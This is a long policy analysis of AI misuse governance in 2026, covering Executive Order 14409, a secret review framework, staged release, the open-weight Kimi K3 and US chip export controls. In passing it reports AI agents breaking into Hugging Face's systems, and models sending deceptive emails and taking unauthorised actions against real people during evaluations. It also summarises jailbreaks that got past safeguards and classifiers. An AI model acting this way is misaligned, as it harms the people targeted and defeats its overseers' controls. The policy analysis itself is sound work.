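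The Commerce Department could have issued a narrower order, telling Anthropic to send all cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 until the two sides had examined the report, and letting vetted users keep Mythos 5. That would have dealt with the stated danger without taking Fable 5 from people who were using it for medical research. But it would still have relied on a classifier to recognise cybersecurity requests, and officials may have been unwilling to trust one just after hearing that researchers had got around one.

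### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the Commerce Department acted, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which promised a much lighter approach. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), says the United States refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". It also says that advanced AI introduces new national security considerations, and it sets up a way for officials to examine models before release.

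The order directs officials to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities and to choose a threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model meets the threshold, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, whom they and the government choose together. The public may have to wait longer.

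Trump was due to sign an earlier draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after Sacks raised concerns. According to BGR (2026), a Washington lobbying firm, that draft allowed the government up to 90 days for review, while some industry officials had wanted 14. BGR's Sean Cooksey calls the later version's shorter period a minor win for the technology industry and thinks the two versions are otherwise much the same. A longer review gives a developer less time to sell its model before open-weight competitors appear. If an equivalent open-weight model typically appeared four months after a closed one was ready, a 90-day review would leave the developer one month without that competition, and a 30-day review would leave three.

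Under the order, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing a model. This limit applies only to that section, so officials keep their powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers against Fable 5. A developer that declines a voluntary review therefore has to consider what else the government might do.

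Much of the order concerns defence. It gives agencies 30 days to start strengthening government systems, and directs them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can coordinate the discovery and repair of software flaws. Like DNA screening, these measures can work whichever model an attacker uses, and they place little burden on developers. But funding may be a problem. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for Congress, points out that the order relies on existing funds and that the Treasury had not specifically requested any for the clearinghouse.

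The same briefing identifies weaknesses in the review. Developers may decline to take part, the criteria may be too narrow, and 30 days may be too short to find a danger. Government systems would also hold details of many companies' models, which hackers might try to steal. For terrorism, the most important weakness is that the threshold measures only cyber capabilities. The review would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping with pathogens, even though biological attacks account for most of the benefit of access limits in the worked example.

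The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres, which don't depend on AI developers for money, assess the standards. The NSA also has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking. The order allows for restrictions on how the government uses a model during the review, but outsiders can't tell how strict they are.

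### The framework that nobody can read

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. On 3 August the White House said they had met the deadline, but Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that the White House wouldn't disclose the framework's contents or say when companies would start using it. The executive order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework.

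The next day officials showed the framework to selected companies. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 4 August gives the fullest account of its contents, based on information from people briefed on the meetings. The framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art capabilities" that pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. During the 30-day review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, log access in detail and limit its own employees' use. Limiting employees' use could reduce the risk of losing control of the model during internal use, a risk the order doesn't mention, but it would also slow research that depended on the model.

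The framework excludes open-weight models. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that this leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most. The exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, because they would face fewer regulatory obstacles. But smaller and open-source developers worry that customers will prefer closed models that appear to have the government's approval.

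Critics with different politics dislike the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable federal rules, said that a rulebook can't protect the public if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes regulation, called the result a "de facto licensing regime". They could both be right, because a secret voluntary process may be too weak to stop a determined company and still give officials a good deal of informal power over the others.

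By September companies were still working largely from memory, because officials had not let them copy or photograph the text. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) of 9 September quotes one person who summarised the definition of a frontier model as "you know what I mean". The framework also had no process for publicly reporting incidents, which became more obvious after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the June order.

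In a separate initiative, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, suggests that the White House took the opposite approach to the June order by relying on companies to police themselves.

| Document | Models covered | Who examines them | Public text |
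|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (June) | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Government, for up to 30 days | Yes, except the threshold |
| Framework (August) | Closed, state-of-the-art models with national security risks | Officials from several agencies, for up to 30 days | No |
| Accord (September) | Models made by the six signatories | Companies' own teams, outside auditors and board committees | Yes |

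All three are voluntary. The accord at least covers biological and chemical threats as well as cybersecurity, but an auditor hired by the company may be less willing than a government to delay a profitable release.

On 4 October Trump set up a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days, until the start of February 2027, to make recommendations. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the task force is considering compulsory incident reporting. On 3 December the task force met the signatories and set dates for carrying out the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to hire an external auditor by the end of December and aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by the end of January.

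As of December 2026, the August framework appears to still be in place, voluntary and unpublished, while the administration has shifted its public effort to the accord. It has not announced a repeal of the June order or a merger of the two schemes.

### The case for reviewing models before release

Governments have reviewed technologies with both civilian and military uses for decades, and a hacking tool that runs on any laptop seems a reasonable candidate for such review. Reviewing a model before release can find problems while few people have it and they are easier to fix. Officials already had some practice, since Reuters' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access* reported in May that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, often on versions with reduced safeguards.

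But a review can't rule out that someone will find a jailbreak later. In the weeks before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours working with Anthropic to attack the model's safeguards. The government still recalled the model after three days. A longer review might have caught Amazon's technique, but it would not have caught every one. Officials and developers also need to agree in advance on how to respond to jailbreaks found after release.

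Testing carries its own risk. Nolan reports that Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during the UK institute's cyber evaluations in July, including sending deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off important safeguards. A government that asks for the least restricted versions of all powerful models needs laboratories that can contain these versions.

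The secrecy is easier to fix. In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) accepts that some test methods should stay classified but wants developers to be able to predict whether a review will apply to them. She points to export rules on encryption, which list the key lengths that trigger controls while the government keeps its assessment methods secret. She also proposes that a model go on sale automatically when the review period ends, unless officials invoke a legal power and explain why in writing, which the developer could appeal.

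A published threshold would help developers more than terrorists, who don't submit models for review. However, developers could train a model to score just under it. To address this, De Mooy proposes using the public threshold as a first screen, combining it with tests of dangerous capabilities, and updating the criteria as models change.

### Staged release

A developer can also give a model's most dangerous functions to a small group and withhold them from everyone else until defenders have had time to prepare. Anthropic did this through Project Glasswing, sharing an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, with about 50 organisations so they could find and repair flaws in their software. When it later released Fable 5, the public got most of the same model's abilities, but not its hacking abilities.

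OpenAI took a similar approach in September with GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. Axios reported at the time that OpenAI had reserved Astra's full cyber capabilities for a small group of testers. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests. Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI doesn't give the two versions separate names, but both companies rely on safeguards to keep the public version from doing what the restricted one can.

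The main argument for staged release is that it gives defenders a head start. Suppose that vetted organisations repair 20% of the remaining serious flaws each month, and that attackers get an equivalent model after four months. About 41% of the flaws would then remain (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41). If the government cuts off the vetted organisations for half a month, as it did with Mythos 5, about 46% would remain. If instead a longer list of partners raises the monthly repair rate to 30%, about 24% would remain. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why it was a mistake to treat Glasswing's members like anonymous members of the public.

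A longer list of approved organisations means more repairs, but also more people who might leak access or misuse it. Rural hospitals and small software projects need help most and are the least likely to have anyone negotiating for them. De Mooy counts roughly 100 organisations on the list and finds no published criteria for choosing them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

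The government has already influenced these lists without a formal process. Earlier in 2026 the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organisations, citing national security and doubts that the company had enough computing power for both its existing users and the government. De Mooy also describes a two-week period in which OpenAI limited access to GPT-5.6, and attributes such arrangements to government pressure and companies' judgement that resisting would leave them worse off. Officials who can choose which companies get the best defensive tools can also reward their friends, and Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War makes that danger easier to imagine.

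Even so, staged release fits the terrorist threat better than the June order did. It separates people by what they need the model for and whether someone has vetted them, which is a better guide to risk than nationality. The public keeps the functions that pose little danger, and a developer can widen access gradually if nothing goes wrong. Developers can adopt staged release without a law, but they can also abandon it under commercial pressure.

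An emergency power is still defensible, because a developer might discover a serious jailbreak and refuse to act. A better version of the June order would state the danger in writing, exempt vetted defenders and expire after a fixed time unless officials renewed it. Such an order would work only on models that a company can switch off. If someone published an open-weight model as capable as Mythos 5, defenders could rely only on the fixes they had already made.

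## The open release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, launched Kimi K3 as an online service on 16 July 2026 and published the model's weights on 27 July. Because the weights are public, nobody can shut the model down. The Commerce Department could shut down Fable 5 in an evening because Anthropic controlled access to it.

### The joint UK–US evaluation

In the days between the launch and the publication of the weights, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3's hacking ability. They released *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

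Each of the 41 tasks in the ExploitBench test asks a model to turn a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack. The worst outcome for a victim is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target machine. K3 never achieved this, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 tasks. K3 scored 32% overall, ahead of the 24% for GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June.

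The other test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models did so in six and seven.

K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits or attack the network. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody gave it initial access and directed it to attack.

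An attacker may need only one success. If K3's true success rate is one in ten, ten attempts would give about a 65% chance of at least one complete attack. But a single success in ten attempts is also compatible with a rate below 1% or above 40%. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built a route through it. On a well-run network, early failures might alert somebody before a later attempt succeeded.

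An attacker who chooses K3 also gives up less than the gap between 17 and 28.5 steps suggests. The institutes switched off the American models' public safeguards to measure their full ability. For a terrorist with an ordinary account, those stronger models may refuse the task, while K3 attempts it and gets about halfway.

The evaluation didn't cover biology, and the nearest evidence concerns other models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models used for comparison. RAND had already found in tests that several open-weight models were roughly comparable to frontier models in biology.

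### What a terrorist gains and still lacks

People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can remove its safeguards, and the provider's other defences no longer apply to them. Nobody monitors what they ask a private copy of K3, so there is no suspicious account for investigators to find and no referral to the police. Nobody can withdraw those copies either. If researchers discover next year that K3 gives real help with a weapon, Moonshot can fix its own service but not anyone else's copy. There is also no vetting, because people can download the weights without proving where they work. TechInformed reports that Moonshot attached a custom licence to the weights, but this would mainly deter people who fear being sued.

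Premise 2, that limits on access to models reach terrorists, therefore fails for anyone who can run K3 privately. How many terrorists could do that is a separate question. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, proposes describing possible attackers by six attributes: technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. An open model can supply some of the knowledge and perhaps some of the skill, but the attacker has to find the rest.

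Hardware is the most obvious obstacle. K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, so just loading the model would take 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Neither a teenager at home nor a Boko Haram unit with a few laptops has that hardware.

Renting the chips from a cloud company is easier than buying them, but the attacker must still set up the model and keep it running without attracting attention. Boko Haram's lower-ranking fighters lacked the skills to use even ordinary chatbots, though one competent supporter abroad might run the model for the whole group. A smaller open model needs less equipment but is usually less capable.

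These obstacles would largely disappear if a hosting company in a permissive country offered K3 without its safeguards. Users would then need only an account, and Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark suggests that a model stripped of its safeguards complies with nearly every request. The price would probably not deter them. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with $85 with the closed models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

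K3's release makes controls on materials more important, because even a free model that complies with harmful requests doesn't supply explosives, laboratory equipment or DNA. But a model that can operate a computer may be able to carry out an entire cyberattack by itself.

### How much time restrictions on closed models buy

Researchers measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by finding an earlier closed model with similar scores and counting the months between the two releases. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the lag on its index of general ability has averaged four months since January 2026.

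AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. On simulated networks, it only matched Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

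Other estimates of the lag are longer. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* covers general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses newer Epoch data on GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2.

| Source | Open-weight models | Ability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Leading models since January 2026 | General | 4 months |
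| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| Digital Watch, citing CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests. Developers can also train a model to do well on public tests, which Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI* compares to take-home exams. This could make open models look closer to the frontier than they are. But AISI may have underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them.

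A restriction on a closed model delays an attacker by roughly the length of the lag, because afterwards the attacker can use an open model. In the worked example, access limits were worth about 0.08 over the year with a four-month lag, after subtracting the harm done by the vetting system. With a seven-month lag, they would be worth about 0.30.

That calculation covers a single model, but developers keep releasing new ones, and access limits delay terrorists' use of each new ability. While they last, the limits therefore keep terrorists a few months behind the frontier. That delay matters a great deal when a new model is the first that can guide a novice through making a pathogen, but very little when the model is only better at drafting emails.

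An average lag can also hide the arrival of a dangerous ability. AISI warned that its figures didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump in hacking ability that it saw in April with Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, in August. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that it can build complete exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview can, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100% of their simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so their comparison needs some caution. But CAISI also assessed GLM-5.3 and judged it the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

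Six or seven months before August is January or February, before Mythos Preview existed. Barry's estimate and Anthropic's can both be right if GLM-5.3 does the same kind of thing as Mythos Preview but less reliably. Defenders should probably plan for the shorter interval, because an unreliable attack is still dangerous if it costs little to repeat.

Restrictions might also lengthen the lag. The White House claimed that Moonshot built K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. If that is true, tighter control of Fable's outputs could have slowed K3, but Semafor notes that some experts doubt the claim. Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days in total when K3 launched, which left little time for distillation, although a developer could distil another model late in training. Denying chips to Chinese developers might lengthen the lag too.

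### Toner's adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that nonproliferation is the wrong aim for policy on AI misuse. Developers keep finding cheaper ways to reach any given level of ability. At first only a few companies can afford to reach it, and a government can monitor them. Later, thousands of organisations can, and a government that still wanted to contain the ability would need increasingly intrusive control over ordinary computing. Toner calls the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and she wants governments to use it to prepare defences.

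Unlike delay, preparation can keep reducing losses after the ability has spread. Suppose an ability causes an expected loss of 0.1 a month once terrorists can use it. A four-month delay prevents 0.4 of that loss in total. If defenders use those four months to cut the later losses by 30%, they prevent another 0.03 every month from then on, and after 14 months the preparation has prevented more loss than the delay did.

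Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview is a reasonable example of what Toner recommends. Fasano and colleagues report that the vetted organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a similar model. Somebody still has to write a repair for each flaw, and every user has to install it.

Mozilla publishes fixes for the Firefox browser before it ships them to users. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether AI could exploit this delay. GLM-5.3 used the fixes to identify the flaws and built attacks that succeeded against six recent Firefox releases. With $1,000 of computing, it could produce an attack that read a victim's files and stole saved passwords when the victim loaded a web page. Every fix that defenders publish can therefore help attackers until it reaches users, and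 a campaign to find thousands of flaws will produce thousands of fixes.

Mozilla can shorten that gap, and most browsers update themselves. Defenders of older systems have a harder job. At the 20% monthly repair rate in the staged-release example, about 21% of the serious flaws remain after seven months. If power station operators repair only 3% a month, 81% remain. These rates are invented, but for the slower operators even the longest measured lag is too short to fix most of the flaws.

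Defences against a pandemic take even longer to build. The measures Toner favours include broad-spectrum antivirals, a universal flu vaccine and factories that could quickly produce large amounts of a new vaccine. None of these will be ready four months after a closed model first becomes able to help with a pathogen. Governments would have to start years earlier, based on a forecast, and keep paying even if it proved premature. Compulsory DNA screening could come sooner because companies already know how to do much of it.

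Toner is probably right that any ability will spread eventually, and that a government that treats access limits as a permanent solution will be unprepared when it does. Her argument gives less reason to relax the limits where defences take years to build. Delaying an attack that could kill millions is valuable even if defenders make no progress in the meantime. Someone can agree with Toner about how to use the time before an ability spreads and still want more of it.

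### What open models are good for

Open models help defenders as well as attackers. The Decoder notes that Hugging Face used open-weight models while fighting off the OpenAI agents that broke into its systems in July. AISI uses open-weight models for some of its safety research, which requires access to a model's internal numbers. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patients' data to a provider, and the provider can't alter or discontinue the hospital's copy.

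That independence also limits the concentration of power. If only closed models existed, a few companies and the governments with power over them could decide who had access to advanced AI. Had the British hospitals that lost Fable 5 overnight been using an open-weight model, they would have kept it whatever the Commerce Department ordered. But an autocrat can also use an open model for surveillance without asking a foreign company. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has warned that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism". OpenAI sells access to closed models, so its staff have a stake in the argument.

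Publishing weights can also strengthen a country's position. Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that Moonshot stopped accepting subscriptions three days after it unveiled K3 because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Once the weights were public, companies elsewhere could serve the model on their own chips. Businesses that build products on a Chinese model may stay with it. The model may also repeat the Chinese government's preferred account of history, although users can remove the propaganda along with the safeguards.

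An American developer that stops publishing weights gives up some of this influence. It also removes few options from terrorists, because Chinese developers make the leading open models. If an American ban on publishing weights raised the expected loss from rivalry by only 5%, it would add 0.15 to the expected loss in the worked example. It would barely reduce the expected loss from terrorism as long as an equally good Chinese model was available.

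### Options for open weights

#### Tests before release

The joint evaluation of K3 came out four days before the weights, but neither institute had the power to delay their release. Zhang finds that governments recognise withholding weights as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear rule for when to require it.

A rule based on how much a model adds to the existing risk would be easy to satisfy. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on practical biological knowledge. But other leading open models did about as well, so the release added less risk than the score suggests. Any developer can make the same argument, and many small increases can together greatly expand what terrorists can do. A fixed limit on ability would prevent that if all the leading developers accepted it. Developers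 should also test how easily somebody could strip the safeguards from their own model, since a determined attacker would use the version without them.

#### Filtering training data

Removing a model's refusals is easier than restoring an ability it never learned. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, Moonshot removed material related to hacking from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and kept general coding skills. The company announced the model in October 2026 and planned to publish it by 4 November. On Moonshot's own test, the filtered model scored 81.0% and a similar unfiltered version scored 90.5%, but nobody outside the company has verified the results.

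The filtered model therefore failed 19% of the time instead of 9.5%, but it was still better at hacking than its predecessor, probably because finding flaws in programs takes much the same skills as writing programs. Filtering may work better in biology, because few ordinary users need the information in specialist papers on dangerous viruses. An attacker with the weights and the filtered-out papers could still train the model on those papers, but this would take more skill than removing a refusal.

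Moonshot says it aims to avoid publishing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Taken literally, that allows it to publish weights with any cyber ability that a closed model already has, including abilities that Anthropic and OpenAI restrict to vetted users.

#### Duties on hosting firms

K3 is so large that most people who want to use it will need somebody else's chips, which makes it promising to regulate the firms that run open models for customers. Governments could require these firms to verify their customers' identities, keep safeguards switched on and look for signs of planned attacks. This would restore some of the monitoring and vetting that are lost when a developer publishes a model's weights. Vetted researchers could be exempt, because some safety work requires altered models.

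A company that only rents out chips is harder to include because its customers load their own files, and checking those files would destroy the privacy that leads many businesses to choose open models. The duties would also miss anyone who owned enough chips, used a small model or found a host in a country without such rules. A duty to check customers and report specific threats would carry less risk of state surveillance than a duty to store every conversation.

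#### Bans

A ban on downloading Chinese models would mostly affect companies that obey the law, and Semafor's columnist calls enforcement futile. He recommends preparing for a world in which anyone can download a powerful model without safeguards. A week after K3's launch, he thought Chinese open models couldn't yet do much damage. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 the following month, which suggests there may be little time to prepare.

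Hendrycks and colleagues' proposal for an international ban on open-weight models with an expert virologist's skill is more promising, because it targets one catastrophic use and leaves most open models alone. It would work only if China enforced it. In October the Chinese government proposed related export controls, which would ban exports of AI technology for generating malware and restrict tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities. If Chinese officials apply such rules to published weights, they could stop a release that American law cannot reach, so cooperation with China may matter more for open models than any American ban.

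## US chip export controls on China

The United States can make it harder for a Chinese developer to train a model, though it can't stop the developer from publishing one. Since October 2022 it has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips while leaving American companies free to buy them. If this restriction on a rival's training works, it weakens premise 3, because a country can limit its own training at less risk to its lead when its rival is also slowing down.

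### From the first controls to December 2026

The 2022 rules covered chips above set levels of processing power and chip-to-chip data speed. Nvidia then designed products just below those levels. According to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*, officials tightened the rules a year later to cover these products and extended them to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad.

In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chip exports worldwide. In May, days before the rule was due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce it. Chinese companies could therefore go on renting Nvidia chips in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore.

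In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a chip two generations behind its best. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main terms, which were published in January 2026. Officials would consider each application individually instead of refusing by default. Shipments to China could not exceed half the quantity sold to American customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory had to test the chips, and the government would collect a 25% tariff. Nvidia's stronger Blackwell and Rubin chips remained off limits.

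Officials approved far more chips than China received. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that companies asked to ship 3.4 million H200s and comparable AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, and the Commerce Department approved 879,000. About 31% of those were for four companies that the Pentagon lists as having alleged links to China's military. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) notes that the licence records are marked "Approved, not shipped", and in July a Commerce official told Congress that exports so far had been minimal.

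China's government was part of the reason, because it has limited H200 imports to encourage companies to buy Chinese chips. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that the government approved the first deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, only in August, and that most of the H200s the US allowed each company to buy had to stay outside the mainland. Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, while several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each.

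Nvidia reported $2.4 billion in sales of licensed chips to China for the quarter that ended on 25 October. If those sales included all 600,000 chips in Hong Kong, the average price would have been $4,000 per chip, which is implausibly low. Nvidia may not have counted most of the chips as sales, or one of the figures may be wrong. On 17 November the company said it had stopped these shipments but did not explain why.

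Two days later a new rule restricted the rental route by requiring a licence if a data centre anywhere in the world gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 750 H100 or H200 chips. Most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until February 2027 to get a licence or drop those customers.

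The Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power fell outside the export rules, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials had also asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because they thought they needed one. A data centre challenging the rule could cite both the advice and the request to Congress.

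In early December 2026 the rule was in force. Nvidia could still legally sell H200s to China with a licence but had not announced that it would resume sales. Congress was considering bills to require location tracking in advanced chips and to let legislators block licences. Some may pass as part of the yearly defence bill.

### How fewer chips slow a developer

Developers use chips to train models, to run experiments that show them what to train next, and to answer users' questions. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 40,000 to serve customers. If it loses half its chips and keeps serving every customer, it has 10,000 left for training and experiments instead of 60,000. It can protect its research only by turning customers away, as Moonshot did when it stopped accepting subscriptions to Kimi K3.

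A simple formula gives a rough idea of how long a shortage delays a developer. Suppose the leader trains its best model with *k* times as much computing power as its rival can use, and better methods divide the computing power needed for a given ability by *g* each year. The rival can then match the model after

t = ln *k* / ln *g* years.

For illustration, if *g* is 3, a rival with half the leader's computing power is about eight months behind, and one with a tenth is about 25 months behind.

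Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* reports that researchers in both countries put the American lead at about six months, within the range of estimates for Chinese open-weight models. With *g* at 3, a six-month lag implies that Chinese developers train with more than half as much computing power as American ones. Chinese chip production can't explain so small a gap. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Chinese developers must be getting chips elsewhere, concentrating what they have on a few large training runs, or learning from American models and published research, and are probably doing all three.

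### Smuggling, rented computing and efficiency

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that in 2026 China got 24% of its AI computing power by renting chips abroad and another 22% from smuggled chips. By this estimate, almost half of China's AI computing power came through routes that the controls had left open or failed to close.

Smugglers send whole servers through intermediary companies in third countries. Mint describes a case in which an American official visited a warehouse in South-East Asia to check on a company's Nvidia servers, and the company showed him dummies fitted with stickers peeled from the real ones. Prosecutors allege that the company had sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China. Only eight such officials were working worldwide in 2025, though the number should reach 20 by the end of 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had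 long maintained that there was no evidence of smuggling. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that on 3 December he told senators he believed it was happening.

All the totals are uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 advanced chips into China by the end of 2025, but under its upper estimate, smuggled chips would provide most of China's AI computing power. ChinaTalk considers the total in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reliable only to within a factor of ten, mainly because little is known about smuggling and rentals.

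If the Institute for Progress is right and the United States ended both the rentals and the smuggling, Chinese developers would lose 46% of their computing power, which by the formula above would put them about seven months further behind. If it ended three-quarters of the rentals and a quarter of the smuggling, they would lose about 24% and fall about three months further behind. The second outcome is more realistic because the two routes are partly substitutes. Mint reports that some people in the industry expect that small companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to hide from officials and smuggle their chips into China.

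Efficiency could matter more than either. Berkeley researchers Gupta and Reddie point out in *The LLM Mirage* (2026) that Chinese companies trained strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 on chips that complied with the export rules. Scarcity may have encouraged this efficiency. Kyle Chan told a House committee in written testimony that limited access to computing power and capital is partly why China's AI industry concentrates on efficient models and on getting people to use them.

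However, some of this apparent efficiency may come from smuggled chips. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* describes a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of leading Chinese open models that suggest developers trained them on banned Blackwell chips. Stricter enforcement could slow Chinese developers a lot if they have kept up by using smuggled chips, but it will slow them only a little if they have kept up through better methods.

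Early signs suggest that the November rule is having an effect. Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips* reports that Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to lease data centre capacity in Indonesia, and that Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) may delay its next model from November to 2027. Tencent's president said the rule "sets everyone back in China". But Zhipu's planned release date was at most 11 days after the rule took effect, and existing renters have until February, so the delay may have other causes.

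### Effects on the five risks

Chip controls are mainly meant to reduce the risk from rivalry. They may also reduce autocratic risk abroad, since the Chinese state would have less computing power for running powerful models on its own population. This effect is probably small, because facial recognition needs far less computing power than a frontier model. The November rule also exempts shops' and social media companies' recommendation systems, which also determine what people see.

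Chip controls let US officials hand out valuable favours at home. *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*, in The Business Times, observes that China chip policy under Trump depended largely on personal ties between the president and a few chief executives. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren suggested that Nvidia's donations, including a pledge of $25 million towards a White House ballroom, might explain why it got what it wanted. She offered no proof of a bargain. But companies have a strong reason to please officials who approve chips by the hundred thousand, one application at a time. Giving Congress a say over licences and publishing licensing records promptly would both reduce this danger.

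Chip controls do almost nothing about terrorism, because terrorists don't train their own models. Slowing Chinese developers might delay by a few months at most the open-weight models that terrorists could run privately. The controls could also encourage developers who are short of chips to publish their weights, so that other companies can run the models for users. The same is true of biological misuse, except by state programmes that train their own models.

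The effect of export controls on the risk of losing control of AI depends on how Chinese and American developers respond. A Chinese developer with fewer chips will take longer to build a dangerous system, but it may skip safety tests to catch up. American companies could use a larger lead to be more careful, though the controls don't require it.

### The case for selling chips to China

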